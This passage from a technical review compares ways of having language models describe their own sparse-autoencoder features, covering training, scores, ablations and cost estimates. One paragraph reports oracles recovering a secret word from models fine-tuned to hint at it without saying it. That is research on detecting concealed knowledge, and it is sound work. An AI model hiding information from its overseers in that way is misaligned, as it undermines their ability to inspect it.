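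The two estimates measure different things. The tourism feature falls into Liu and colleagues' second group, but the description "tourism" would probably pass a test that only requires the judge to distinguish texts about Malibu from texts about unrelated subjects. How often an input description fails to predict the output therefore depends on how precise the prediction has to be.

### What a decoder direction should reveal

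Most self-interpretation methods insert a feature's decoder direction, but none of the scores in the comparisons described so far measures that direction's effect on the model's output. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the decoder determines what the active feature contributes to the output. Reading activating passages therefore gives an explainer information about the encoder, while reading the decoder direction gives it information about the contribution. This suggests that self-interpretation should do better against external descriptions on output scores than on input scores.

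The evidence for this prediction is indirect. Vocabulary projection also starts from the decoder direction, and for Gemma's residual-stream features, its descriptions scored better on outputs than descriptions based on activating examples. But an external model wrote those vocabulary-projection descriptions from a list of tokens. In self-interpretation, the model processes the vector as a word in its prompt, so the definition it gives may describe what the vector would mean as an input.

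One small experiment also suggests that the argument is too simple. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried vocabulary projection with the encoder weights in place of the decoder direction. If the encoder determines when a feature is active, its tokens should have done better on the input test, but they passed less often than the decoder's: 14% against 27% on 64 Llama features, and 25% against 29% on 24 GPT-2 features. The confidence intervals overlap, and the encoder may be harder to read as a list of words. The researchers didn't run this comparison on the output test, where the decoder should have its main advantage if the argument is right.

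Training may remove any such advantage. An explainer trained on an external pipeline's labels learns to describe a decoder direction in terms of inputs, even if the direction is more informative about outputs. *SAEExplainer* has since measured output scores for a trained self-interpreter, but such scores can't separate the effect of the vector from that of the training labels.

A direct test would give the same untrained explainer the encoder row and the decoder direction of each feature, then score both descriptions on inputs and outputs. If the argument is right, the decoder's advantage should be larger on outputs than on inputs. This gap should also grow with the angle between the two vectors, since nearly parallel vectors should produce nearly the same description. Features from early and late layers would need separate averages, because even a correct description of an early feature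 may not match the words the model writes.

To test the effect of training, researchers could fine-tune two copies of the explainer on the same decoder directions, one with labels written from activating passages and the other with labels written from token changes. If the first copy describes inputs as well as the second describes outputs, the labels matter more than the source of the vector. The same output test should include external descriptions written from token changes, since an external pipeline can also use output evidence.

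## SAEExplainer against labels written by GPT-5 and Claude

The fine-tuned Llama and the small adapter were compared mainly with the kind of labels they had learned from. In June 2026, He, Zhao and colleagues set a harder test in *SAEExplainer*. Their explainer, also called SAEExplainer, learns from Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o mini wrote. It is also compared with labels that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the same features. Unlike the earlier explainers, it gets feedback from the feature itself during training. That feedback is very close to one of the measures in the test, which makes the results harder to interpret.

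### Training on activation feedback

He and colleagues start from the instruction-tuned version of the model under study and train a separate explainer for each layer, using LoRA. They insert the decoder direction $\mathbf{v}$ in the same way as Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*. After the model's second layer, they add it to the activation $\mathbf{h}$ of a placeholder token:

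$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}.$$

The added vector is always as long as the activation already there, so nobody has to search for an injection scale. The explainer gets used to this one scale during training, which has five steps:

1. The explainer learns to reproduce the default labels of 10,000 features (20,000 to 40,000 for larger dictionaries).
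2. For 5,000 or 10,000 other features, it writes six candidate descriptions each, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. A language model writes four short texts from each candidate. The researchers run the target model on these texts, and the candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any token.
4. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred description. The rejected one is the best of those that scored at least 15% lower, or the worst candidate if none did.
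5. The explainer trains on these pairs, and steps 2 to 5 are then repeated once with the improved explainer, usually on the same features.

The researchers drop features for which no candidate reaches a minimum activation, or for which the six scores are nearly the same. Step 5 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

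Here $x$ is the prompt with the inserted vector, $y_w$ is the preferred description and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the explainer in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the explainer before the round, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss compares each description's probability under $\pi_\theta$ with its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and falls as this ratio grows for the preferred description relative to the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ controls how close the explainer stays to its earlier version.

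The reward has a bias towards narrow descriptions. Suppose the city-name feature has these four candidates among its six, with made-up scores:

| Candidate | Highest activation | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| "European capitals" | 44 | Preferred |
| "names of cities" | 40 | Unused |
| "travel destinations" | 36 | Rejected |
| "geography" | 12 | Unused |

The pair is useful because it trains the explainer to avoid a vague description. But the preferred candidate leaves out most of the cities that activate the feature, and the reward doesn't penalize this omission. A candidate also needs only one of four texts to activate the feature strongly, so chance can determine which of two similarly good candidates is preferred.

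### Activation Oracles

One baseline, the Activation Oracle, is a self-interpretation method with a much wider purpose. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tune a model to answer any question about activations inserted into its prompt. The input can be a single activation, a sequence of activations, the difference between two models' activations, or an SAE feature.

Their training data has about a million examples in three parts. In the first, the oracle receives activations from a conversation and answers questions about the assistant's hidden instructions, such as what tone it should use. The second turns seven classification datasets into yes-or-no questions ("Is this a negative review?"). In the third, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. This task needs no labels and can use any text.

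Karvonen and colleagues mainly test whether oracles can uncover information that a model doesn't reveal in its output. In one test, they used copies of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, but it identified the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

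They tried SAE features as training data. For Qwen3-8B, they generated descriptions for about $1,000, kept the roughly 45,000 that scored above 80% in detection, and turned them into yes-or-no questions. The oracle became much better at describing features but did not surpass the GPT-5 mini baseline. Since the extra data barely helped with the hidden-knowledge tasks, they left it out of the final mixture.

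The standard oracle isn't trained to describe decoder directions, so a poor result on them is weak evidence about its other uses. *SAEExplainer* doesn't explain how He and colleagues trained or prompted their oracles. Karvonen and colleagues report an oracle for Gemma 2 9B but none for the other two models in the comparison.

The original activation oracles also often give answers too generic to be useful, or invent details, according to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026). This would hurt them here, especially the generic answers, because another model has to write activating text from the description. Training on better questions, with activations from several layers, raised the benchmark score from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes a case in which an oracle's answers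 about topics censored in Chinese models came mostly from its own prior knowledge.

### Scores for three models

The main measure, generative accuracy, comes from *SAGE*. A language model writes ten sentences from the description, and the score is the percentage that push the feature above half of its highest recorded activation. This is stricter than Pepper and colleagues' hit rate, which counted any activation at all. He and colleagues used 300 held-out features per layer, with GPT-5.4 mini as the evaluating model:

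| Target model, layer | Activation Oracle | Default labels | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 20 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 31 | 27.0 | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 15 | 31.2 | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 25 | 21.8 | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, 10 | 29.7 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 53.6 |
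| Gemma 2 27B, 22 | 10.2 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 26.6 |

SAEExplainer scores highest in every row, 2.7 to 9.3 points above Claude's labels, which are always the best external ones. The oracle always scores lowest.

The next table gives the input and output scores, adapted from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' two tests, as "input / output":

| Target model, layer | Activation Oracle | Default labels | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
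|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 20 | 58.7 / 61.7 | 62.7 / 62.7 | 71.3 / 63.3 | 77.0 / 63.3 | 77.3 / 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 31 | 64.7 / 62.7 | 70.3 / 57.3 | 86.3 / 63.0 | 86.3 / 64.0 | 84.3 / 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 15 | 41.7 / 70.7 | 49.0 / 69.3 | 61.3 / 71.7 | 63.3 / 70.0 | 68.0 / 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 25 | 50.7 / 70.0 | 56.0 / 69.0 | 75.0 / 73.3 | 77.3 / 75.7 | 77.7 / 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, 10 | 55.3 / 60.7 | 67.3 / 64.0 | 73.3 / 62.3 | 72.7 / 62.0 | 82.7 / 67.7 |
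| Gemma 2 27B, 22 | 27.0 / 35.3 | 38.3 / 33.0 | 42.0 / 39.3 | 46.7 / 40.0 | 51.0 / 38.3 |

SAEExplainer leads in five of the six settings on inputs and in five of the six on outputs. The exception on inputs is layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, where GPT-5 and Claude both score two points higher. The exception on outputs is layer 22 of Gemma 2 27B, where GPT-5 scores 40.0 and Claude 39.3. The output exception hardly matters, because all five methods score close to the 33.3 expected from guessing.

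Some of SAEExplainer's leads are tiny. Its input score is a third of a point above GPT-5's, or one feature out of 300, in both layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and layer 25 of Llama. Across four training runs with different random seeds on another layer, its input score ranged from 75 to 79 and its output score from 67 to 71, on a test set of 100 features.

The SAEExplainer paper tests significance in only one setting, layer 15 of Llama. There, SAEExplainer led GPT-5 by 4.7 points on the input measure (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.0) and by 6.0 points on the output measure (0.0 to 12.0). The paper also reports a lead of 5.9 points in generative accuracy, but that calculation uses a score of 52.5 for GPT-5. The main results give 54.5, which would reduce the lead to 3.9. The significance test did not include Claude, the strongest rival on generative accuracy.

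### How much a better external explainer changes

In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Claude's labels have nearly twice the generative accuracy of GPT-4o mini's, although both come from external pipelines. Averaged over the six settings, the default labels score 27.4, Claude's 43.0 and SAEExplainer's 48.6. If He and colleagues had compared SAEExplainer only with the default labels, they would have reported a lead of 21 points. Using Claude as the external explainer closes about three quarters of that gap. Beating old Neuronpedia labels, as Li and colleagues and Pepper and colleagues do by small margins, is therefore weak evidence of an advantage over external pipelines in general.

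Paulo and colleagues had found much smaller differences between explainers, but they measured detection, which penalizes general descriptions less. The labels may also differ for reasons other than the explainer, because He and colleagues took them from Neuronpedia and don't report whether all three models saw the same passages and prompt.

A newer model doesn't always write better labels. In layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, GPT-5's labels score lower than the default ones in generative accuracy (35.3 against 37.6) and on outputs. GPT-5 can also miss the pattern completely, as it did when it labeled a Llama feature that responds to "Hates" in film titles as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". The test sentence based on that label, about an analyst who "checks" and "signs", did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's description mentioned both the word and the film titles.

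External pipelines can also improve by testing their own descriptions. *SAGE* has GPT-5 propose several hypotheses about a feature, write sentences to test them, and revise them based on the resulting activations. For one feature of Qwen3-4B, the GPT-5 label on Neuronpedia was "English negative contractions". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the description to "can't".

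SAGE and its single-pass baseline used the same explainer, GPT-5, and the same example passages. Over twelve layers of three models, generative accuracy averaged 0.30 for the baseline's labels and 0.59 for SAGE's. Each layer's result is noisy because it covers only ten features, but SAGE scored higher in all twelve. Its gain of 28 points is larger than SAEExplainer's average lead of 8 points over GPT-5's labels, though the models and features differ, so the two figures can't be used to rank the methods.

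SAEExplainer's baselines did not include SAGE. The comparison therefore tests self-interpretation only against strong models that wrote labels without checking them, and does not show how SAEExplainer would do against an external explainer that also learns from activations.

### Training on the score

SAEExplainer's reward and generative accuracy both measure how strongly a feature responds to short texts that a language model writes from the description. To separate the two, He and colleagues used different prompts for training and evaluation. The evaluation also counts how many of ten sentences succeed, whereas the reward takes the best of four. But both prompts ask for texts of 15 to 30 words that clearly express the description, so an explainer that learns which wording produces strong activations in training will usually have an advantage in the evaluation too.

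On layer 15 of Llama, nearly all of the explainer's lead over the labels it had copied came from the feedback. The final scores imply that after the supervised stage it scored at most 47.7 on inputs and 71.0 on outputs, about the same as the labels' 49.0 and 69.3. The first round of DPO then raised the input score by 20.3 points and the output score by 5.0, and the second round added a little more.

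One feature's score rose as DPO changed its description. After supervised training, the explainer described the feature as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the ten test sentences succeeded. After one round of DPO, the description was about shipbuilding and naval history, and eight succeeded. After two rounds, it was about the commissioning, cancellation and fate of Royal Navy ships, and all ten succeeded. The last description is better for writing activating text, but He and colleagues didn't run a detection test to check whether it also covers the weaker activations.

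Another ablation shows a downside of optimizing harder for the reward. He and colleagues compared two, six and ten candidates per feature on layer 12 of Gemma 2 9B. With more candidates, the preferred description is more extreme. Generative accuracy rose with each increase, the input score stayed about the same, and the output score fell. They acknowledge a trade-off between strong activation and broader meaning, and chose six candidates as a compromise.

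The paper treats very strong activations as further evidence of success. In the "Hates" example, a sentence listing three such films reached an activation of 12.4, four times the highest value Neuronpedia had recorded. But a sentence can produce an activation this strong by packing in trigger words that ordinary text would spread out.

In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B to write text that activates a given direction. The only reward was the activation, apart from a small length penalty. Batches of eight such texts activated the target SAE feature 89% of the time, and for 30% of features they exceeded the strongest activation in the corpus. Yet an explainer wrote worse descriptions from these texts than from ordinary corpus passages, possibly because the texts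 were less varied. Their model writes examples and SAEExplainer writes descriptions, but in both cases strong activation is an incomplete guide to what a feature represents.

### The more independent checks

The input score only partly checks for this problem. It is more lenient than generative accuracy, but it still uses text written from the description, and the writing model is prompted to include words from that description. Longer descriptions may have an advantage, as in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' study, and SAEExplainer's are often long. For example, its description of the feature for the Dart programming language mentions a core library, a particular file, the "Zone" class and two other programming terms. The researchers didn't control for length.

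The output score is less directly tied to the reward, because it depends on what the model writes when the feature is amplified. SAEExplainer averages 67.1 on this score, compared with 62.5 for GPT-5 and 62.2 for Claude. A better external explainer also helps less here than on the input score, since the default labels already average 59.2. This is consistent with passages containing limited information about a feature's effects. The oracle's results fit this explanation too. It scores below the default labels on inputs in all six settings but above them on outputs in four, mostly by only one or two points.

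This partly supports the idea that decoder directions are better evidence about outputs than about inputs, but the feedback makes it hard to tell. On Llama, the output score after supervised training was at most 1.7 points above the labels', so the vector alone gave little advantage there. The scores at different depths of Gemma 2 9B don't fit the idea well either. Between 70% and 90% of the way through the model, SAEExplainer's output score fell to its lowest value while its input score stayed above 80. But Arad and colleagues had found that late features have the clearest effects on output. An explainer that learns from labels and rewards about inputs may fail to mention those effects.

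He and colleagues also ran a test with people. Three annotators each read descriptions of 50 features, without knowing which method had written them. For every feature they saw two texts, one that strongly activates it and one with a similar meaning that leaves it at zero, and chose the one that fitted the description. Guessing would get 25 right:

| Source of the description | Average correct out of 50 |
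|---|---|
| Default labels | 31.0 |
| Activation Oracle | 31.7 |
| GPT-5 | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 43.7 |

This is probably the best evidence for SAEExplainer. The inactive texts are close in meaning to the active ones, so a description can't pass just by naming the general topic, and no language model has to apply the description. But SAEExplainer leads Claude by only three features, and the active texts are all strong activations, which the reward favours. A description limited to European capitals, for example, would do well if the active text were about Paris.

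The researchers also checked whether different features get different descriptions. For 2,000 Llama features, they took the 10% of pairs whose decoder vectors are least similar and counted how often the two descriptions were among the 10% most similar. This happened for 15.9% of those pairs with the default labels, 6.7% with Claude's and 3.7% with SAEExplainer's. Shuffling the descriptions among the features should give about 10%, so SAEExplainer's descriptions reflect differences between the decoder vectors. However, the measure suits an explainer that reads those vectors, and it can't show that a description is correct.

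A fairer comparison would give both methods the same feedback. The external explainer could write six labels per feature and keep the one whose texts activate the feature most, or a model that reads passages could go through the same two rounds of DPO. Selection alone might narrow the gap, as it did for the paraphrased labels in Pepper and colleagues' experiment.

### Stated limits

He and colleagues name two limitations. The first is the extra computation. For the 8B and 9B models, the supervised stage and each round of DPO take about an hour on a single A100 GPU, and collecting preference data takes another three to four hours per round. The total is nine to eleven hours for one layer, and about twice that for the 27B model. The second limitation is that the explainer must be the instruction-tuned version of the target model, so that the vectors have the right number of entries. They haven't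 tested explainers with a different architecture.

The method also needs many external labels to start. In an experiment on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, He and colleagues cut the number of labelled features from 10,000 to 5,000 and used the other 5,000 as new data for the second round of DPO. The resulting explainer did worse overall, so the feedback could not make up for the missing labels. That layer's dictionary has 16,384 features, so in the better run, with 10,000 labels, an external pipeline had already described 61% of them before SAEExplainer generated any descriptions.

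## SAEVerbalizer and the cost of each approach

SAEExplainer needed external labels for more than half of a dictionary before it could describe the rest, so training such an explainer may not save anything. Meng and colleagues think it does, arguing in their August 2026 paper on SAEVerbalizer that external pipelines are inefficient because the whole procedure, from corpus to summaries, has to be repeated for each new dictionary. Their trained explainer, the "verbalizer", needs only decoder directions. They give no prices for either method, but other researchers have published enough figures for a rough comparison.

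### Training on filtered labels

Meng and colleagues fine-tune instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters, using a separate copy for each SAE. Each SAE has 262,000 features. The prompt ends with "The target concept is:", and the model completes the sentence. At the SAE's own layer, the researchers add the decoder direction $\mathbf{v}$ to the activation $\mathbf{h}_i$ of each of the last four prompt tokens:

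$$\mathbf{h}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + \alpha\,\bar n\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}.$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average length of the activations at those tokens, and $\alpha$ is 0.2, so the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical activation. Values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1.0 gave nearly the same results, while 0.01 was much too weak. Each value had its own training run, so these results show that the model can learn to read vectors of many lengths, but not that a trained verbalizer would still work if the length changed.

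The labels come from Neuronpedia, and most of them were unusable. Meng and colleagues first inspected 200 random features from layer 31 of the 27B model. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. The label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label.

The researchers therefore used another language model, Qwen3-30B, to filter the labels. Given a label and up to 12 activating passages, it rated from 1 to 5 how consistent the passages were and how specific the label was. It also judged whether each passage fitted the label. A training label had to score at least 4 on both ratings and fit at least 87.5% of its passages. "Gold" labels, which the researchers used only for testing, had to score 5 on both. They trained on 12,000, 24,000 or 48,000 labels per SAE, depending on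 how many passed the filter.

### Agreement with the labels

To test the verbalizers, Qwen3-30B compared each new description with the feature's Neuronpedia label and answered yes or no. There were three test sets per SAE. Two contained 1,000 features sampled from the whole dictionary, one with labels that met the training standard and one with gold labels. The third contained 200 gold-labelled features with low index numbers, which these SAEs prioritise during training. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that agreed with the label after training on 12,000 labels:

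| Model | Layer | Whole dictionary, training standard | Whole dictionary, gold | Low index, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7 | 19.6 | 14.6 | 33.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 32.9 | 35.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16 | 48.1 | 49.2 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53 | 24.5 | 20.2 | 46.0 |

Trained on 48,000 labels, the 27B model at layer 16 reached 52.3% and 56.1% agreement with the labels on the larger test sets and stayed at 80.5% on low-index features. Most of the gain came from the first 1,500 labels, which raised agreement from 1–3% in the untrained model to 36.4%, 41.3% and 74.0%.

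The low scores in late layers may come more from the method than from the features. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so a vector inserted after layer 22 passes through only three more before the model has to describe it. Li and colleagues and Pepper and colleagues avoid this by inserting every vector at the start of the model. Inserting directions from Gemma 3's late layers at an early layer would show whether the verbalizer needs more layers to process them. Meng and colleagues also suggest that the amount of later computation matters, but note that each layer has a different SAE, so the features may also be harder to describe in some layers than in others.

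### Why agreement is weaker than a functional score

A functional score, such as detection or generation, tests a description against the feature's activations, while an agreement score compares it with another description. If Neuronpedia labelled the city-name feature "travel" and the verbalizer also wrote "travel", the judge would count a success, although a detection test with recipes, flight delays and passages about Nairobi might expose the mistake. Agreement also can't give a description credit for improving on the label, because it treats the label as correct. Li and colleagues' judge often marked their explainer wrong because the label was bad.

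The judge was also lenient, as it was told to accept descriptions that were broader or narrower than the label, or that had a strong direct association with it. "Geography" might therefore count as agreeing with "names of cities", though it would do badly in generation scoring. Accidental agreement is probably rare, although there was no baseline with mismatched labels to measure it. The 1B model, trained on 12,000 labels at layer 22, still agreed with the labels only about 4% of the time on the larger test sets.

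The filter also limits the results, because it kept only features whose passages had a clear pattern and a label that fitted them. An external pipeline had therefore already succeeded on every test feature. The 56% does not cover the features that the filter removed, which were the large majority at layer 31.

Some of the verbalizer's descriptions are promising. For a feature whose strongest activation is consistently on "sometimes", Neuronpedia's label is "introduces contingencies" and the verbalizer wrote "sometimes". For one active on "nasty", Neuronpedia's label is "describing bad or unpleasant things" and the verbalizer wrote "nasty". The untrained Gemma 2B often failed to name the word. But Meng and colleagues selected these cases, and they report no functional scores that would show how common such descriptions are.

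### Reuse on other dictionaries and models

The researchers also applied the 27B verbalizer, without further training, to a different SAE for the same layer, with 65,000 features. Agreement was 64.4% and 65.9% on the larger test sets, higher than on the SAE it had trained on, but a much lower 56.5% on low-index features. The researchers used the filter to build new test sets for this SAE, so these may have been easier or harder than the original ones.

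This is the best evidence for the cost argument, since a laboratory that trains a new SAE on the same layer could describe its features almost for free. However, two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn some of the same directions, so some test features may be near-copies of training features even though they come from a different dictionary. For those features, the verbalizer could simply reproduce a label from training. Li and colleagues' nearest-neighbour baseline would show how much of the 64% requires more than this kind of memorization.

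For other models, Meng and colleagues train an adapter that translates activations into the space of the 27B model. They run both models on the same web text and fit a matrix $W$ and a constant $\mathbf{b}$ so that, if $\mathbf{x}$ is the other model's activation for a token, $W\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}$ is close to the 27B model's activation for the same token. A decoder direction $\mathbf{v}$ is a difference between two activations, so the constant cancels and the direction translates to $W\mathbf{v}$.

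| Features from | Explainer | Whole dictionary, training standard | Whole dictionary, gold | Low index, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | Its own verbalizer | 17.6 | 14.7 | 35.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | 27B verbalizer with adapter | 18.2 | 17.4 | 39.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 9 | Its own verbalizer | 37.6 | 39.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 9 | 27B verbalizer with adapter | 32.8 | 32.1 | 49.0 |

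The adapter scores about the same as the model's own verbalizer on the 1B model and five to seven points lower on the 4B model. The low-index results are slightly biased toward the adapter, because the researchers used that test set to choose when to stop training it. All three models also belong to the same family and split text into the same tokens, which makes the activations easy to pair.

Training the adapter requires a corpus but no feature labels. The chosen versions were trained on about 25 million and 33 million tokens, run through both models. Paulo and colleagues use 10 million tokens to collect activating passages. An adapter therefore avoids the work of writing new labels but still requires processing text, which was part of the original complaint about external pipelines.

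Verbalizers can also describe vectors that have no entry in any dictionary. When Meng and colleagues averaged a feature for love and enthusiasm with one for coffee and inserted the result, the model generated "love of coffee". An external pipeline would first need a way to determine which passages count as examples of the combination.

### What an external description costs

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that describing a million features would cost $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each description used about 960 input tokens and 30 output tokens. For all 1.5 million features of its GPT-2 dictionaries, it estimated a total of $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

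Paulo and colleagues later put the cost at $200 per million descriptions with Llama 3.1 70B. That looks low, because their estimates for scoring imply a price of about $0.34 per million tokens. At that price, the 40 passages in each prompt would alone cost about $440 per million features. Token counts are more useful than dollar figures here, because prices change quickly and the counts can be multiplied by a model's current price.

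Pipelines that test their own descriptions cost far more to run than single-pass ones, which use about 1,000 tokens per description. Liu and colleagues measured 796,000 tokens per feature for SAGE and 758,000 for their own agent, DAFI. Claude Code, a general coding agent, used 13.3 million tokens when they set no limit. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent is also among the more expensive, at $0.39 to $1.70 per feature.

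The corpus pass takes comparatively little compute, at least for a large dictionary. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token, so a 27B model needs about $5\times10^{17}$ operations to process 10 million tokens. An A100 GPU running at 40% of its peak speed would take a little over an hour. Computing and storing the feature activations requires additional resources, and rare features need more text, but one pass covers every feature in the dictionary. Liu and colleagues make the same point and add that the pass is wasteful for someone who only wants to describe a few features.

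Even then, an external pipeline can avoid it. DAFI can insert tokens from the model's vocabulary into a very short template and record which ones activate the feature. On 100 features, refined descriptions reached an input score of 88.5% when they started from this evidence and 91.4% when they started from Neuronpedia's passages.

### The break-even number

Suppose a laboratory wants to describe $N$ features. Let $P$ be the cost of the corpus pass, $e$ the cost of one external description, $K$ the number of training labels, $T$ the cost of training and $s$ the cost of one description by the trained explainer. Then

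$$\text{external} = P + eN, \qquad \text{trained} = P + Ke + T + sN.$$

The corpus pass appears in both because the training labels also come from passages. The trained explainer becomes cheaper when $N$ exceeds

$$N^* = \frac{Ke+T}{e-s}.$$

The largest verbalizers took Meng and colleagues about two hours on four A100s, or eight GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, $T$ is $16. Pepper and colleagues give a similar figure for the 70B adapter, about 10 GPU-hours. However, an appendix lists 9 to 15 hours with three GPUs, which could mean as many as 45 GPU-hours.

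Nobody has published $s$, but it must be small. Pepper and colleagues measured 1,521 tokens per second for an 8B model on an A100 and assumed that speed is inversely proportional to model size. Under that assumption, a 27B model writing 15 tokens per description would produce about 108,000 descriptions an hour, at $0.00002 each.

With $K$ = 48,000, these figures give the following results. The last two columns are for a whole dictionary of 262,144 features, without the corpus pass:

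| External explainer | Cost per description ($e$) | Break-even number ($N^*$) | All external | Trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, single pass | $0.0002 | 142,000 | $52 | $31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, single pass | $0.0034 | 53,000 | $891 | $184 |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, cheapest case | $0.39 | 48,000 | $102,000 | $18,700 |

Training a verbalizer saves only $21 on an entire dictionary with a cheap explainer, but more than $80,000 with an agent. This calculation treats all the descriptions as equally good, and nobody has shown that a verbalizer trained on an agent's labels would produce descriptions as good as the agent's.

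The break-even number is always at least $K$, however expensive the external descriptions are, because the laboratory has to buy $K$ of them anyway. According to Kim and colleagues, dictionaries typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, so a verbalizer that needs 48,000 labels can't break even on the smallest. With 1,500 labels at Claude's price, it would break even at around 6,000 features, but its agreement on the larger test sets would be about 15 points lower.

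### Existing labels and discarded ones

If the labels already exist, the laboratory pays only for training, and the break-even number falls to $T/(e-s)$, which is about 89,000 features with Llama, 4,700 with Claude and 41 with the agent. This applies to anyone working with a model that Neuronpedia covers. Meng, Li and Pepper and their colleagues all used existing labels, so someone else had already paid for the corpus pass and the descriptions.

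Reusing a verbalizer has a similar effect. At Claude's price, the labels and training are a one-time cost of $179. Each further dictionary of 262,144 features for the same layer would then cost about $5 to describe, compared with $891 for an external pipeline, which would also need another corpus pass. The cost of covering other layers is less certain. Each of Meng and colleagues' verbalizers serves one layer, so covering a whole model this way would require paying for labels and training dozens of times. But Pepper and colleagues' adapter worked across all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that one round of training may be enough.

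Filtering raises the cost for a laboratory that starts from nothing. If only 11.5% of labels are usable, as in the sample from layer 31, the laboratory has to write about 104,000 labels to get 12,000 usable ones. At Claude's price, the break-even number rises to about 110,000, and the filter itself costs extra. Getting 48,000 usable labels would require writing 417,000, which is more than the number of features in the dictionary. By then the external pipeline would have described every feature, and the verbalizer could only improve on its labels.

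The filter may not be necessary. Li and colleagues got good results training on noisier labels, as did Pepper and colleagues, and Meng and colleagues don't report a run without filtering for comparison. Labels can also come from other sources. Pepper and colleagues trained one adapter on about 840,000 descriptions of Wikipedia topics. The descriptions cost about $300 and can be reused to train an adapter for any model whose activations are available, but the adapter trained on them did badly in detection on SAE features.

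### The cost of checking

All these figures are for writing descriptions. Checking them costs more, and an explainer that reads vectors doesn't change that. Paulo and colleagues estimate the price of scoring each description on 100 passages, converted here to a million features:

| Score | Llama 3.1 70B as scorer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $5,880 | $55,000 |
| Fuzzing | $6,760 | $62,000 |
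| Simulation, all tokens at once | $36,000 | $315,000 |
| Simulation, token by token | $187,000 | $2.19 million |

Embedding scoring costs about $500. Detection with Llama costs around 29 times as much as Paulo and colleagues' figure for writing the descriptions. By contrast, EleutherAI's 2024 estimate puts detection with GPT-4o mini at $125 per million features, less than the $160 for writing, but it covers only five passages per feature. With 100 passages, detection would cost $2,500.

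Running detection and fuzzing with Llama on a dictionary of 262,144 features costs about $3,300. Adding this to both costs in the first row of the break-even table gives $3,365 for the external pipeline and $3,344 for the trained explainer, a difference of less than 1%. Detection and fuzzing also need activating passages, so the laboratory still has to run the corpus pass.

Generation scoring avoids the corpus pass but takes a lot of computing time. Pepper and colleagues spent about 136 GPU-hours on evaluation, including 59 on generation scoring with the 70B model, and 50 to 80 on training all their adapters. A laboratory that chooses among several candidates, as they did, has to run the scoring for every feature it describes.

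A laboratory that only wants to know the average quality of its descriptions can score a sample. This won't identify bad descriptions outside the sample, but it is cheap. Meng and colleagues measured agreement on 1,000 gold-labelled features. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, a detection test on those features would cost about $6 for the verbalizer's descriptions and another $6 for Neuronpedia's.

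## Natural language autoencoders and descriptions of single activations

Most of the experiments so far describe features, which recur across many passages. Someone investigating a model's behaviour often wants to know what it represents at a single token, for example just before it gives a strange answer. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method for this, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Its built-in score measures how well a second model can rebuild the activation from the description. Other researchers have since questioned what a high score shows, and whether such descriptions contain more than a reader could get from the input text.

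### Why the usual pipeline doesn't apply

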